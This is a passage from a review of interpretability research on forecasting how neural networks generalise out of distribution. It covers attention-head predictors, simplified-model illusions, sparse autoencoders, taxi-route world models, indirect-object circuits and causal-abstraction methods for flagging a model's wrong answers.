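The question-formation experiment applies the same idea to a language task, using 79 larger transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million weights. The models turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary is always the one in the main clause, so a model could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary. These rules give different questions on the OOD sentences. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary begins its question with "Doesn't", while one that moves the main clause's auxiliary begins with "Does".

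Li and colleagues looked for a head in the first three layers that puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main-clause auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of ID sentences. Fifty-nine of the 79 networks had one. Of those 59, 76 per cent favoured the structural rule OOD, and they made up 85 per cent of all the networks that favoured it. These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 networks favoured the structural rule, so predicting it for every network would have been right 67 per cent of the time. That prediction would have been right for 76 per cent of the networks with such a head and about 40 per cent of those without one.

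The improvement is modest, but training settings can't explain it, because all 79 networks had the same design and training procedure and differed essentially only in their random seeds. The experiment is therefore cleaner evidence than most of the bracket results that a network's internals contain information about its OOD behaviour beyond what its design and training procedure provide.

### A pattern that can work against the rule it forecasts

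If hierarchical heads implement the nesting rule, disabling them should make networks nest less. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head in a network attend equally to all earlier positions. OOD accuracy fell, as expected, in networks with violation-detecting heads, but rose in networks with sign-matching heads. This was despite the presence of each type of head being associated with nesting about equally strongly.

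Flattening all attention at once could confuse one head's effect with those of heads that tend to occur with it, so the researchers also flattened heads one at a time. Separately, they replaced attention patterns with their averages over the test data. The effects of single heads were smaller but went in the same directions.

The contrast has limited bearing on the forecast because it appears when heads are classified by their behaviour on OOD strings, which a forecaster would not have. When the researchers classified heads by ID behaviour, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. The experiment shows that a pattern can accompany a rule while working against it, but the ID pattern used for the forecast usually did contribute to nesting.

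The two classifications differ because heads change their behaviour between datasets. On OOD strings, 25 per cent of the ID sign-matching heads favoured violations, although a sign-matching head should favour the other positions when a string ends at depth zero. The training data may explain this. True ID strings have no violations and false ones never end at depth zero, so no training string has both a violation and a final depth of zero, while every OOD string has both. A head that favours violations when the final depth is zero or below would look exactly like a sign-matching head on ID data and differ only on OOD strings. ID data alone therefore can't show that a head is sign-matching, which is the same ambiguity as with the neuron that might stand for "doctor" or "male".

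It is less clear why networks keep heads that interfere with nesting. Weight decay made OOD sign-matching heads more common, which is evidence that, unlike the first-symbol circuit, they are not leftovers. Li and colleagues suggest that they may be side effects of learning to nest, or useful heads that malfunction on OOD strings. On a string that ends at depth zero, such a head directs attention away from the violations the network must detect to reject the string.

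Ablation on ID data would have revealed little of this. Flattening all attention lowered ID accuracy by only about 0.5 per cent on average, and the effects on ID and OOD accuracy were weakly correlated across networks (0.24). This may be because the networks have backup circuits that are adequate for familiar strings but unreliable on others. Whatever the cause, if ablating a component changes nothing on ID data, that is weak evidence that the component will not matter OOD.

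The question-formation heads showed no such reversal. Disabling them changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average and left ID accuracy perfect, so they predicted the structural rule without measurably supporting or suppressing it. Li and colleagues therefore describe the bracket result as proof that such a split can exist, not as a general pattern. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) found a milder mismatch between attention and causal importance in a transformer trained on a number-theory task. The input position with the largest causal effect, for the prime 31, received almost no attention. The position for 11 was one of the two that received the most attention, but its causal effect was not among the ten largest.

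### Whether a forecast needs a causal explanation

Li and colleagues defend their method by appealing to instrumentalism, the view in philosophy of science that a theory needs only to predict what people will observe. Realists, by contrast, hold that successful theories describe things that exist, such as quarks. If instrumentalism is right, a hierarchical head can be a useful sign of how a network will behave even if it isn't part of the mechanism. Li and colleagues draw a comparison with genetics, where twin studies can inform researchers about inheritance without altering any gene, while editing a single gene may disrupt unrelated processes. In an earlier workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024), Kaufmann, Li and colleagues had already used the same bracket task to challenge the view that only causal intervention can explain a model's behaviour.

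*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* takes a related approach, borrowed from medicine. Doctors use biomarkers to predict the course of a disease without knowing every step in its development. The paper argues that detailed accounts of circuits often predict future failures poorly, and proposes looking instead for measurements of the whole network that indicate them.

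The opposing view is that there is no reason to expect correlations of this kind to hold elsewhere. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence by the claims it can support. Observing a network shows how its components are associated with its behaviour. Intervening on it supports claims about the average effect of an edit over a set of prompts. Claims about what the model would have done on a particular prompt under an intervention nobody carried out need even stronger assumptions. They argue that researchers whose findings fail to generalise have often claimed more than their kind of evidence allows.

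A barometer illustrates both positions. A falling reading predicts a storm without causing it, and the prediction works as long as air pressure drives both. Someone who holds the needle in place learns nothing about the weather. Hierarchical heads may be similar. They can predict nesting if the same training process produces both, but the prediction can fail if a different process produces only one. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 on unseen training settings fits an association that only partly carries over.

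Other evidence gives the causal side some support. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, found that how accurately probes recover syntax from language models' activations does not explain how well the models do on grammar tests. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, report that features with a distinctive causal role are the most robust predictors of correct answers. Lee and colleagues rate the claims that attention yields as neither falsifiable, reproducible nor predictive. That rating is too sweeping, since the hierarchical-head rule yielded falsifiable predictions that did better than chance on held-out networks.

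But a causal finding doesn't automatically carry over to new data either. The weak correlation between ID and OOD ablation effects is one example, and *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* gives another, in which simplified versions of a network match it less faithfully OOD. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) consider methods that examine a language model's internals too fragile for finding belief-like states, and they want interpretability grounded in behaviour. For forecasting, at least, the dispute can be resolved in practice by treating a causal role as a reason to expect that a pattern will remain informative, then testing the pattern on new data.

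### What someone with one large model can use

The correlation describes a population of 270 networks, but most people who need a forecast have one large model and can't train hundreds of copies to learn which internal patterns go with which behaviour. Li and colleagues also caution that random variation may matter less in large models and that single heads may have less distinct roles. Their test on unseen training settings comes closest to the situation of someone with one large model, but its reference networks still had the same task and almost the same architecture as the network being predicted.

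A pattern can also appear in different places in different training runs. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that one additional run reached comparable accuracy on long-distance matches with specialised attention in a different layer. A forecaster who relied on the other runs to decide which layer to check would have missed it.

No independent group appears to have repeated the bracket experiment by late 2026, but several have tried to predict generalisation from circuits in other sets of models. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, studied 48 image classifiers. They extracted a circuit for each class of object in each style of training image, such as photographs or cartoons. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class across styles, minus the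 average similarity between circuits for different classes. A high score means the network uses similar circuits for dogs in photographs and dogs in cartoons, and different circuits for dogs and horses.

On a benchmark with four image styles, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on a held-out style was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for ordinary validation accuracy on the training styles. The forecast needs no images from the new style. But the 48 networks are every combination of four architectures, four training objectives and three forms of regularisation, and networks with the same objective clustered together on both measures. The comparison includes many other methods but not a predictor that uses only the training settings, which was the strongest predictor in the random splits of the bracket networks. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that their ranking converges on the true ranking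 as the number of styles grows, but the proof assumes that better OOD accuracy always goes with a higher score, which is the relationship a forecaster would want to establish.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, likewise found that circuit measures tracked the generalisation of vision transformers better than output-based measures did. Their method can estimate performance only once unlabelled images from the new source are available. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, measure how consistently a network's intermediate representations respond when one part of an input changes. They prove that high consistency on training data limits the extra error on new combinations of familiar parts.

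Comparing many inputs within one model comes closest to addressing the single-model problem. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied 13 language models with up to 32 billion weights. The models' median accuracy was 87 per cent on problems such as "44 + 22 =", 36 per cent when the same problems were written out in English words, and 7 per cent when they were written out in Italian. For each model, the researchers defined the numeric circuit as the 1 per cent of units that contributed most to its answers on the numeric problems.

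Models whose circuit for English number words overlapped more with their numeric circuit were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75). The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and was not statistically significant in Italian. With only 13 models, these estimates are uncertain. Models were also more likely to solve individual problems that engaged the numeric circuit, and they almost always failed problems that barely engaged it. Someone with only one model can use this second result without labelled answers. In this report's terms it is a flag, because the model must process the worded problem first. Number words are also common in text, so the change from numerals to words is not clearly out of distribution.

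On one model with 8 billion weights, de Varda and colleagues found that a simpler signal predicted correctness at least as well as the circuit measure. This signal was the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. In English, the circuit measure and entropy explained similar shares of the variation in correctness, 11.0 and 11.9 per cent. In Spanish, the circuit measure explained 5.3 per cent and entropy 20.4 per cent. The circuit measure still added some information that entropy lacked, and it matched or beat probes trained on held-out numeric problems.

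The results are weaker for less structured behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected responses from language models and asked AI agents to predict how edits to the prompt would change them. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript.

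## Explanations that fail on new data

An explanation can match a model closely on the data researchers used to find it and still lead to wrong predictions on other data. It may be a lossy summary that omits something the model needs only on unfamiliar inputs. It may describe a process that works under training conditions but breaks down under others. Or the model may handle the new inputs with a second mechanism that the explanation never covered. Adding detail can repair a lossy summary, but it won't reveal a mechanism that nobody has looked for.

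### Summaries that drop what the model needs

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* tests whether the simplified version predicts what the full network does. The main experiments used two-layer transformers that predict the next bracket in strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the network must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Its second attention layer does this by comparing nesting depths.

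An attention head computes a query vector q for the current position and a key vector k for each position it can attend to. Its attention to a position is proportional to exp(q · k). The researchers simplified q and k and left the rest of the network unchanged. In one test, they used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions along which these vectors vary most, and kept only the first few. In another, they sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. They fitted both simplifications to 1,000 training strings.

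With as few as four SVD dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the full one on arrangements of brackets that appeared in training. On new arrangements, the full network was still almost perfect but the simplified one did much worse, so anyone relying on the simplified network would have wrongly predicted that the full one would fail too. Simplifying the network by clustering produced a similar gap.

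The errors suggest that the summary kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth. This distinguishes depth 3 from depth 4, but not from depth 5. Such information may be enough for familiar strings, but unfamiliar strings require finer distinctions, which the full network also has.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It gave all of the head's attention to the highest-scoring position, a change that can be computed without training data. This version matched the full network on new arrangements but slightly outperformed it on deeper nesting, where the network's accuracy was about 75 per cent, so a forecast based on the simplification would have been too optimistic there.

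In four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java code, simplifying one attention head at a time also changed more predictions on other programming languages than on Java. This gap was largest for a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the program. On repeated words, the simplified and full networks agreed 75 per cent of the time in Java and as little as 61 per cent in other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no noticeable gap, possibly because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. All these networks are small. Fitting the simplified networks to data from the new source might narrow the gap, but a forecaster who has that data could run the full network on it.

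A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is also a summary, and what it leaves out depends on the text it learns from. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each has 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, one on web text and the other on chat conversations. The model has a known "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. A single feature from the chat SAE reconstructed that direction better than 32 features from the web SAE. The web SAE's closest feature to the direction often responded to harmful words such as "bomb", whereas the chat SAE's responded mostly at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal.

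General measures of quality gave little indication of this. The web SAE accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in activations on web text and 75 per cent on chats. Someone who searched its features for refusal might have wrongly concluded that the model has no distinct internal signal for it. The comparison covers one small model with one SAE per dataset, so chance could explain part of the difference.

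Chance has a large effect on which features an SAE finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors, where 1 means the same direction. The SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features for a model with 160 million weights, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. When they compared nine SAEs of the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features in each SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear interpretations, so a researcher who trains a single SAE could miss meaningful features. Overlap was higher in SAEs that had fewer features or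 trained for longer.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that unstable features contribute little to an SAE's reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Although the individual features differ between seeds, they lie in similar subspaces, so two SAEs may describe the same region of activation space with different axes. These findings are reassuring for ordinary text, but the unstable features mostly respond to rare surface forms, which could be common in a new source. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) points out that abstract features also need to generalize across domains.

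### An accurate map and a lost taxi

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a sequence of compass directions, and the models learned to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

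By the usual checks, all three models had learned the map. Nearly all of their top predictions were legal turns, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91 per cent of the time. A driver who knows the map and the current location can plan a new route after a detour, so the probe results suggest that the models could too. To test this, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a valid route to the destination.

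| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 92% | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The forecast from the probes was badly wrong for the two models trained on shortest routes, and it held for the third only until detours became very frequent. Legal next turns are also weak evidence. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that chooses columns at random has no information about the board, yet it makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time because columns are rarely full.

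Vafa and colleagues designed a stricter test. It takes two routes that reach the same intersection and are headed for the same destination, then checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A perfect model scores 1. The random-walk model scored 0.50, and the others scored 0.10 or less. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, it contained physically impossible streets, and they concluded that the model's internal map was incoherent.

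In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the random-walk model and found that its map is accurate but the model sometimes tracks its position on the map incorrectly. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy. To test whether the model uses this information, they changed its encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 94 per cent of intersections, the model then chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials.

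The model loses track of the taxi's position because its directions for different intersections overlap. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in activation vectors with 1,600 dimensions, and 244 dimensions contain 90 per cent of the variation between intersections. The signal for the true position is usually the strongest, but it weakens sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. These conditions occur in 0.1 per cent of states in ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of states in a test with distant destinations. A single forced turn does no special damage, but repeated ones eventually produce these conditions by pushing the taxi away from its destination.

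So the map was a true explanation, but the process that locates the taxi on it was reliable only under familiar conditions. High average accuracy can hide this weakness. If a model locates the taxi correctly on 99 per cent of moves and its errors are independent, it will complete 50 moves without an error only about 60 per cent of the time. Many errors are harmless because the model stores intersections with the same legal turns close together, but a forecaster needs to know which errors are harmful.

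Beckmann and colleagues knew about the failures when they began, so their explanation is after the fact, but they also tested it. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the success rate with detours from 63 to 72 per cent, which supports their account, though more than a quarter of the rides still failed. In another test, they moved the destination further away without changing the two routes being compared. The score for allowing the same continuations fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the activations still indicated the right intersection at the end of nearly every route.

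In the model trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. This is compatible with the 91 per cent in the table because Vafa and colleagues averaged over examples, which gave busy intersections more weight. Among the five models that Beckmann and colleagues compared, the stricter measure separated those that coped with detours from those that didn't. But a simpler predictor, the type of training data, separated them just as well, since the models that coped were exactly the three trained on random walks.

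### One task, several mechanisms

Indirect object identification is a simple language task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, does this. They describe an algorithm with three steps:

1. Find all the earlier names, which are Mary, John and John.
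2. Remove every name that appears more than once, which is John.
3. Output the name that remains, which is Mary.

Wang and colleagues traced these steps to a circuit of 26 attention heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where. At the end of the prompt, other heads use this information to reduce the attention that "name-mover" heads give to John. The name movers then copy the name they attend to most. When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, GPT-2 small kept 87 per cent of its average preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured as the difference in their logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

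A model that followed the algorithm literally would fail when both names appear twice, because step 2 would remove them both. If it then had to guess, it would favour the wrong name half the time. Wang and colleagues created such prompts by adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name on 23.4 per cent of them, up from 0.7 per cent on the original prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model favoured the wrong name 0.4 per cent of the time, so the added length did not cause the errors.

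The algorithm correctly implied that repeating Mary's name would hurt performance, but the model still favoured the right name more than three times out of four. The circuit may reduce attention to repeated names by degrees without fully excluding them, which would make the three steps a lossy summary. A second mechanism might also help the model favour the right name. Wang and colleagues did not determine the cause, but they noticed that the heads that suppress John also attended to the second mention of Mary, which never appeared in the prompts used to find the circuit.

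GPT-2 small certainly has reserve mechanisms for this task. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads, the preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. Looking only for the components that matter in an intact model can miss such backups. The researchers therefore checked whether the circuit C and the full model M still behaved alike after losing the same set of heads K, by measuring

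|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|,

where F is the average preference for the right name. The difference was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a targeted search found a set for which it reached 3.09, compared with a preference of 3.56 in the intact model. The circuit therefore leaves out components that can matter a great deal once others stop working.

Rewording a task can also change which components matter. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three names instead of two, and extracted a circuit for each variant. They then tested each circuit on other variants with the score

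f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)],

where m is the preference for the right answer, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than having no circuit.

Rai and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuits for seven pairs of variants of the indirect-object task. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in the seventh neither did. Across all four tasks and three models, both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs. Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous, since the circuit for a harder variant may contain the circuit for an easier one. The seven of the 136 pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of different mechanisms. But circuits for completing a repeated sequence transferred both ways every time.

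Some of the losses were large. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Testing it only on questions about the first object would have given no reason to expect the drop.

A high score on a varied dataset doesn't rule out the problem either. Rai and colleagues mixed this box task with arithmetic problems and extracted one circuit from the mixture. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, whereas the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections came from the two separate circuits, so it was probably two mechanisms joined together. Grouping prompts by the connections that matter for each separated the variants in the clearest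 cases. The researchers leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, which a forecaster would need to do.

Poor transfer between circuits does not prove that a model uses a second mechanism. Méloux and colleagues found many equally good circuits in toy networks, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that circuits with little overlap can support the same task in language models. Two researchers could therefore extract different circuits even if the model always used the same mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also argues that a circuit that is faithful on a task's whole distribution is equally faithful on any part of it. That is true if the error limit applies to every prompt. If the limit applies only on average, the error on some parts can be larger, which is also why the accuracy bounds of Gross and colleagues don't carry over to a new distribution.

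*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that circuits can be faithful on average but score badly on individual prompts. It attributes most of these poor scores to how the measure behaves rather than to missing connections. In one example, the error rose from 0.27 to about 80 when the researchers added connections to a circuit that had 31. A bad score on a single new prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has switched to another mechanism.

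### When a claim should carry over

The examples so far concern new inputs to one model. A forecaster may also want to apply an explanation of one model to another, such as its successor. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways a mechanistic claim might carry over between models.

| Respect | What the models would share |
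|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does the same job |
| Developmental | The point in training at which it appears |
| Positional | The layer, or relative depth, at which it sits |
| Relational | The way it works with other components |
| Configurational | The region or shape it occupies in the space of weights or activations |

Trott treats shared function as the minimum and the others as additional evidence. The most promising candidates are mechanisms that operate directly on tokens and clearly help a model predict the next one. One example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Other researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes.

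Trott's own test looked at a simpler component, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. It used Pythia models in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine random seeds for each size. The heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in how strongly the leading head attended to the previous token. The layer in which the heads appeared was much less consistent.

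These results could help forecast when such heads will appear in a similar training run, but not where. They are weaker evidence that the models share a mechanism, because any two quantities that rise once and then level off have similar curves. Trott also measured where the heads attend but did not test what they contribute to predictions.

Trott considers the objection that previous-token heads are too easy a case, and replies that they are meant as a lower bound, since if researchers couldn't generalise about them, they would have little hope with anything more complex. That is reasonable, but success with the easiest case is weak evidence about harder ones. Another objection is that shared function is enough to show that two circuits are the same. Trott agrees that only function is strictly necessary, but argues that a similar history or position should increase confidence in the match.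 Trott also accepts the practical difficulty that few developers release several seeds or intermediate versions of their models, and points to the few open model families for which these are available.

Trott defends the search for general claims against the possible objection that interpretability could just describe individual models, as a biographer describes individual people. Trott replies that the field does in practice look for mechanisms that recur across models, and that without them researchers would have to start again with each new model. Even if automated tools made this easy, Trott argues, researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences they found. Automation also wouldn't solve the problem of new inputs, because the tools would still extract each circuit from a chosen set of prompts.

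## Predicting which answers will be wrong

A mechanism that explains a model's answers on one set of prompts may not produce its answers on another, which makes forecasting hard. But if researchers know which mechanism produces right answers on familiar prompts, they can at least check whether the model still uses it on a new prompt, and distrust the answer if it doesn't. Huang and colleagues tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). Their methods need the activations that the model computes on the new prompt, so they can't predict an error before the model runs on that prompt.

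### Locating a variable inside a network

One of their tasks is a question such as "Does the following item cost between $4 and $9? Item: $6." A person could answer it by making two comparisons:

- L is true if the lower bound is less than the price.
- U is true if the price is less than the upper bound.
- The answer is "yes" if L and U are both true, and "no" otherwise.

This description is a small causal model, because changing L or U can change the answer. A neural network is also a causal model, but with far more variables. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a small causal model correctly describes a large one. Roughly, each variable in the small model must correspond to some part of the network, and changing that part must affect the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the small model's output.

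Researchers test the correspondence with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base prompt and a source prompt, copy some of the activations from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. Suppose the base prompt has bounds of $4 and $9 and an item price of $2. L is false and U is true, so the answer is "no". In the source prompt the item costs $6, so L is true. If the copied activations carry only L, the base answer should change to "yes".

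The hard part is finding the activations that carry L, because a network may spread one variable across many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction, or a small set of directions, in the space of activations. From the activation vectors of the two runs it builds

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source,

where the rows of Q are perpendicular directions of length one and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by QᵀQ keeps only the part that lies along those directions, so r_new matches the source there and the base everywhere else. For example, if Q is the single direction (1, 0), r_base is (2, 5) and r_source is (7, 3), then r_new is (7, 5).

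DAS adjusts Q to minimise the average of −y_cf · log y_new over many pairs of prompts, where y_cf marks the small causal model's answer after the swap and y_new holds the network's probabilities after the swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's answer matches the causal model's. Huang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the network had answered correctly. For the price task, one direction was enough for each comparison. Both directions were at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price, with L in layers 8 to 10 and U in layers 11 and 12.

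### Checking one price question

Suppose a new prompt uses lira signs: "Does the following item cost between ₤4 and ₤9? Item: ₤6." The model answers "yes". Huang and colleagues introduce two ways to judge whether the answer is right. The more successful one, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

1. Record the activations that should carry L and U on the lira prompt. Both should be true if the answer is "yes".
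2. Take a dollar prompt that the model correctly answered "no" because only L was false. Replace its L activation with the one from the lira prompt. If that activation represents "true", the answer should change to "yes".
3. Do the same for U, using a dollar prompt on which only U was false.
4. Repeat with other dollar prompts. The score is the share of swaps that give the expected answer.

If the model answers "no" to the lira prompt, at least one comparison should be false. The method then puts each activation into a dollar prompt whose answer is "yes", and at least one of the swaps should change that answer to "no". A low score suggests that the model's answer to the lira prompt didn't come from the two comparisons, so the method flags that answer. Using many dollar prompts reduces the influence of the other content in any one of them.

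Used this way, the procedure checks the answer against the model's internal comparisons, not the actual prices. If the model wrongly represents "4 is less than 6" as false and therefore answers "no", the swap results will be consistent with the answer and the procedure can miss the error.

The other method, value probing, takes less compute because it needs no swaps, whereas counterfactual simulation needs an extra run for every dollar prompt. Value probing trains a linear classifier on the dollar prompts to predict from the L activation whether L is true. On the lira prompt, the score is the higher of the probabilities the classifier gives to true and false. A probability of 0.98 that L is true suggests that the model has made the comparison clearly, while 0.55 suggests that it hasn't. But the classifier can also give a high score to an activation unlike any it was trained on, if the activation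 lies far enough from the decision boundary.

Neither method needs examples of wrong answers once researchers have located the variables. This is an advantage over ordinary probes for correctness, because wrong answers can be rare and hard to collect.

### Ten shifts in five tasks

Huang and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Besides the price questions, they used the indirect-object task, questions about which country a city is in, and MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. In the fifth task, the model is instructed not to reveal anything about the Harry Potter books, and a user then asks it which book a passage comes from.

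For each task, the researchers changed the prompts in two ways that should not affect the right answer but did lower the model's accuracy. The new prompts differ from those used to find the mechanism, but they may not differ from the model's training data, which the researchers could not inspect.

The methods were compared with two kinds of baseline. One is the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of either the first few tokens it produces or the tokens that contain the answer. The other is a probe trained on labelled right and wrong answers, usually at the last token of the prompt. The scores below are AUC-ROC values for separating right answers from wrong ones, on test sets with equal numbers of each.

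| Task and change | Model accuracy before and after | First-token confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira signs | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Prices: typos and odd symbols | 96% → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.875 |
| Indirect object: names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Indirect object: reworded prompt | 98% → 71% | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.815 |
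| Cities: prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: examples all from Suriname | 90% → 78% | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: options named Alfa, Bravo and so on | 65% → 60% | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| MMLU: added option "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

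Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts. Huang and colleagues report that it improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier baselines. That figure is in percentage points, and is the difference between its average of 0.862 and the 0.723 of first-token confidence. Picking the best baseline for each shift after seeing the results would give an average of about 0.80. Nobody can do this in practice, but the smaller gap shows that part of the gain comes from not having to know in advance which baseline will work best.

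In distribution, the causal methods had little advantage. A last-token probe on dollar prompts scored 0.955, ahead of counterfactual simulation at 0.907. Changing the currency symbol cut the probe's score to 0.627 but lowered counterfactual simulation's only to 0.856. The probe had evidently learned signs of error specific to the dollar prompts. Choosing between the two by their in-distribution scores would have favored the probe, even though it did worse after the change.

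A further experiment varied the severity of the shift. Each prompt gave two worked examples, both from the same country, before asking which country a city was in. With Vietnamese examples, the model's accuracy was 89 per cent, and confidence (after an adjustment to its scale) and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was more than 10 points lower, and adjusted confidence dropped to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. The extra work of simulation therefore helps mainly when the shift is large, which is also when warnings are most needed.

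### What a partial mechanism leaves out

Counterfactual simulation scored lower than another method on two shifts. When MMLU's options became Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta, it scored 0.765 and a last-token probe scored 0.784. On longer Harry Potter passages, it scored 0.860, compared with 0.931 for the model's confidence in the tokens containing its answer.

Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker MMLU results to an incomplete account of the mechanism. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and its questions share only the multiple-choice format. The small causal model therefore has one intermediate variable, the position of the chosen option. Swapping that variable's value can test whether the language model has chosen an option and can turn that choice into the right letter, but not the knowledge or reasoning behind the choice, where many errors presumably arise.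 The known mechanism for the Harry Potter task is similarly incomplete, with a variable for whether to refuse.

Another problem is that a complete mechanism can make it unnecessary to look inside the network to find errors. For the price and indirect-object tasks, the small causal model is itself a program that gives the right answer, so anyone who can write it down can run it on the new prompt and catch every error by comparing its answer with the network's. A list of cities and countries would do the same for the geography questions. In the Harry Potter task, the researchers found failures by searching the outputs for book titles and the author's name, then checking them by hand. Only MMLU lacks an easy substitute, and there counterfactual simulation beat the best baseline on one shift (0.810 against 0.770) and lost on the other.

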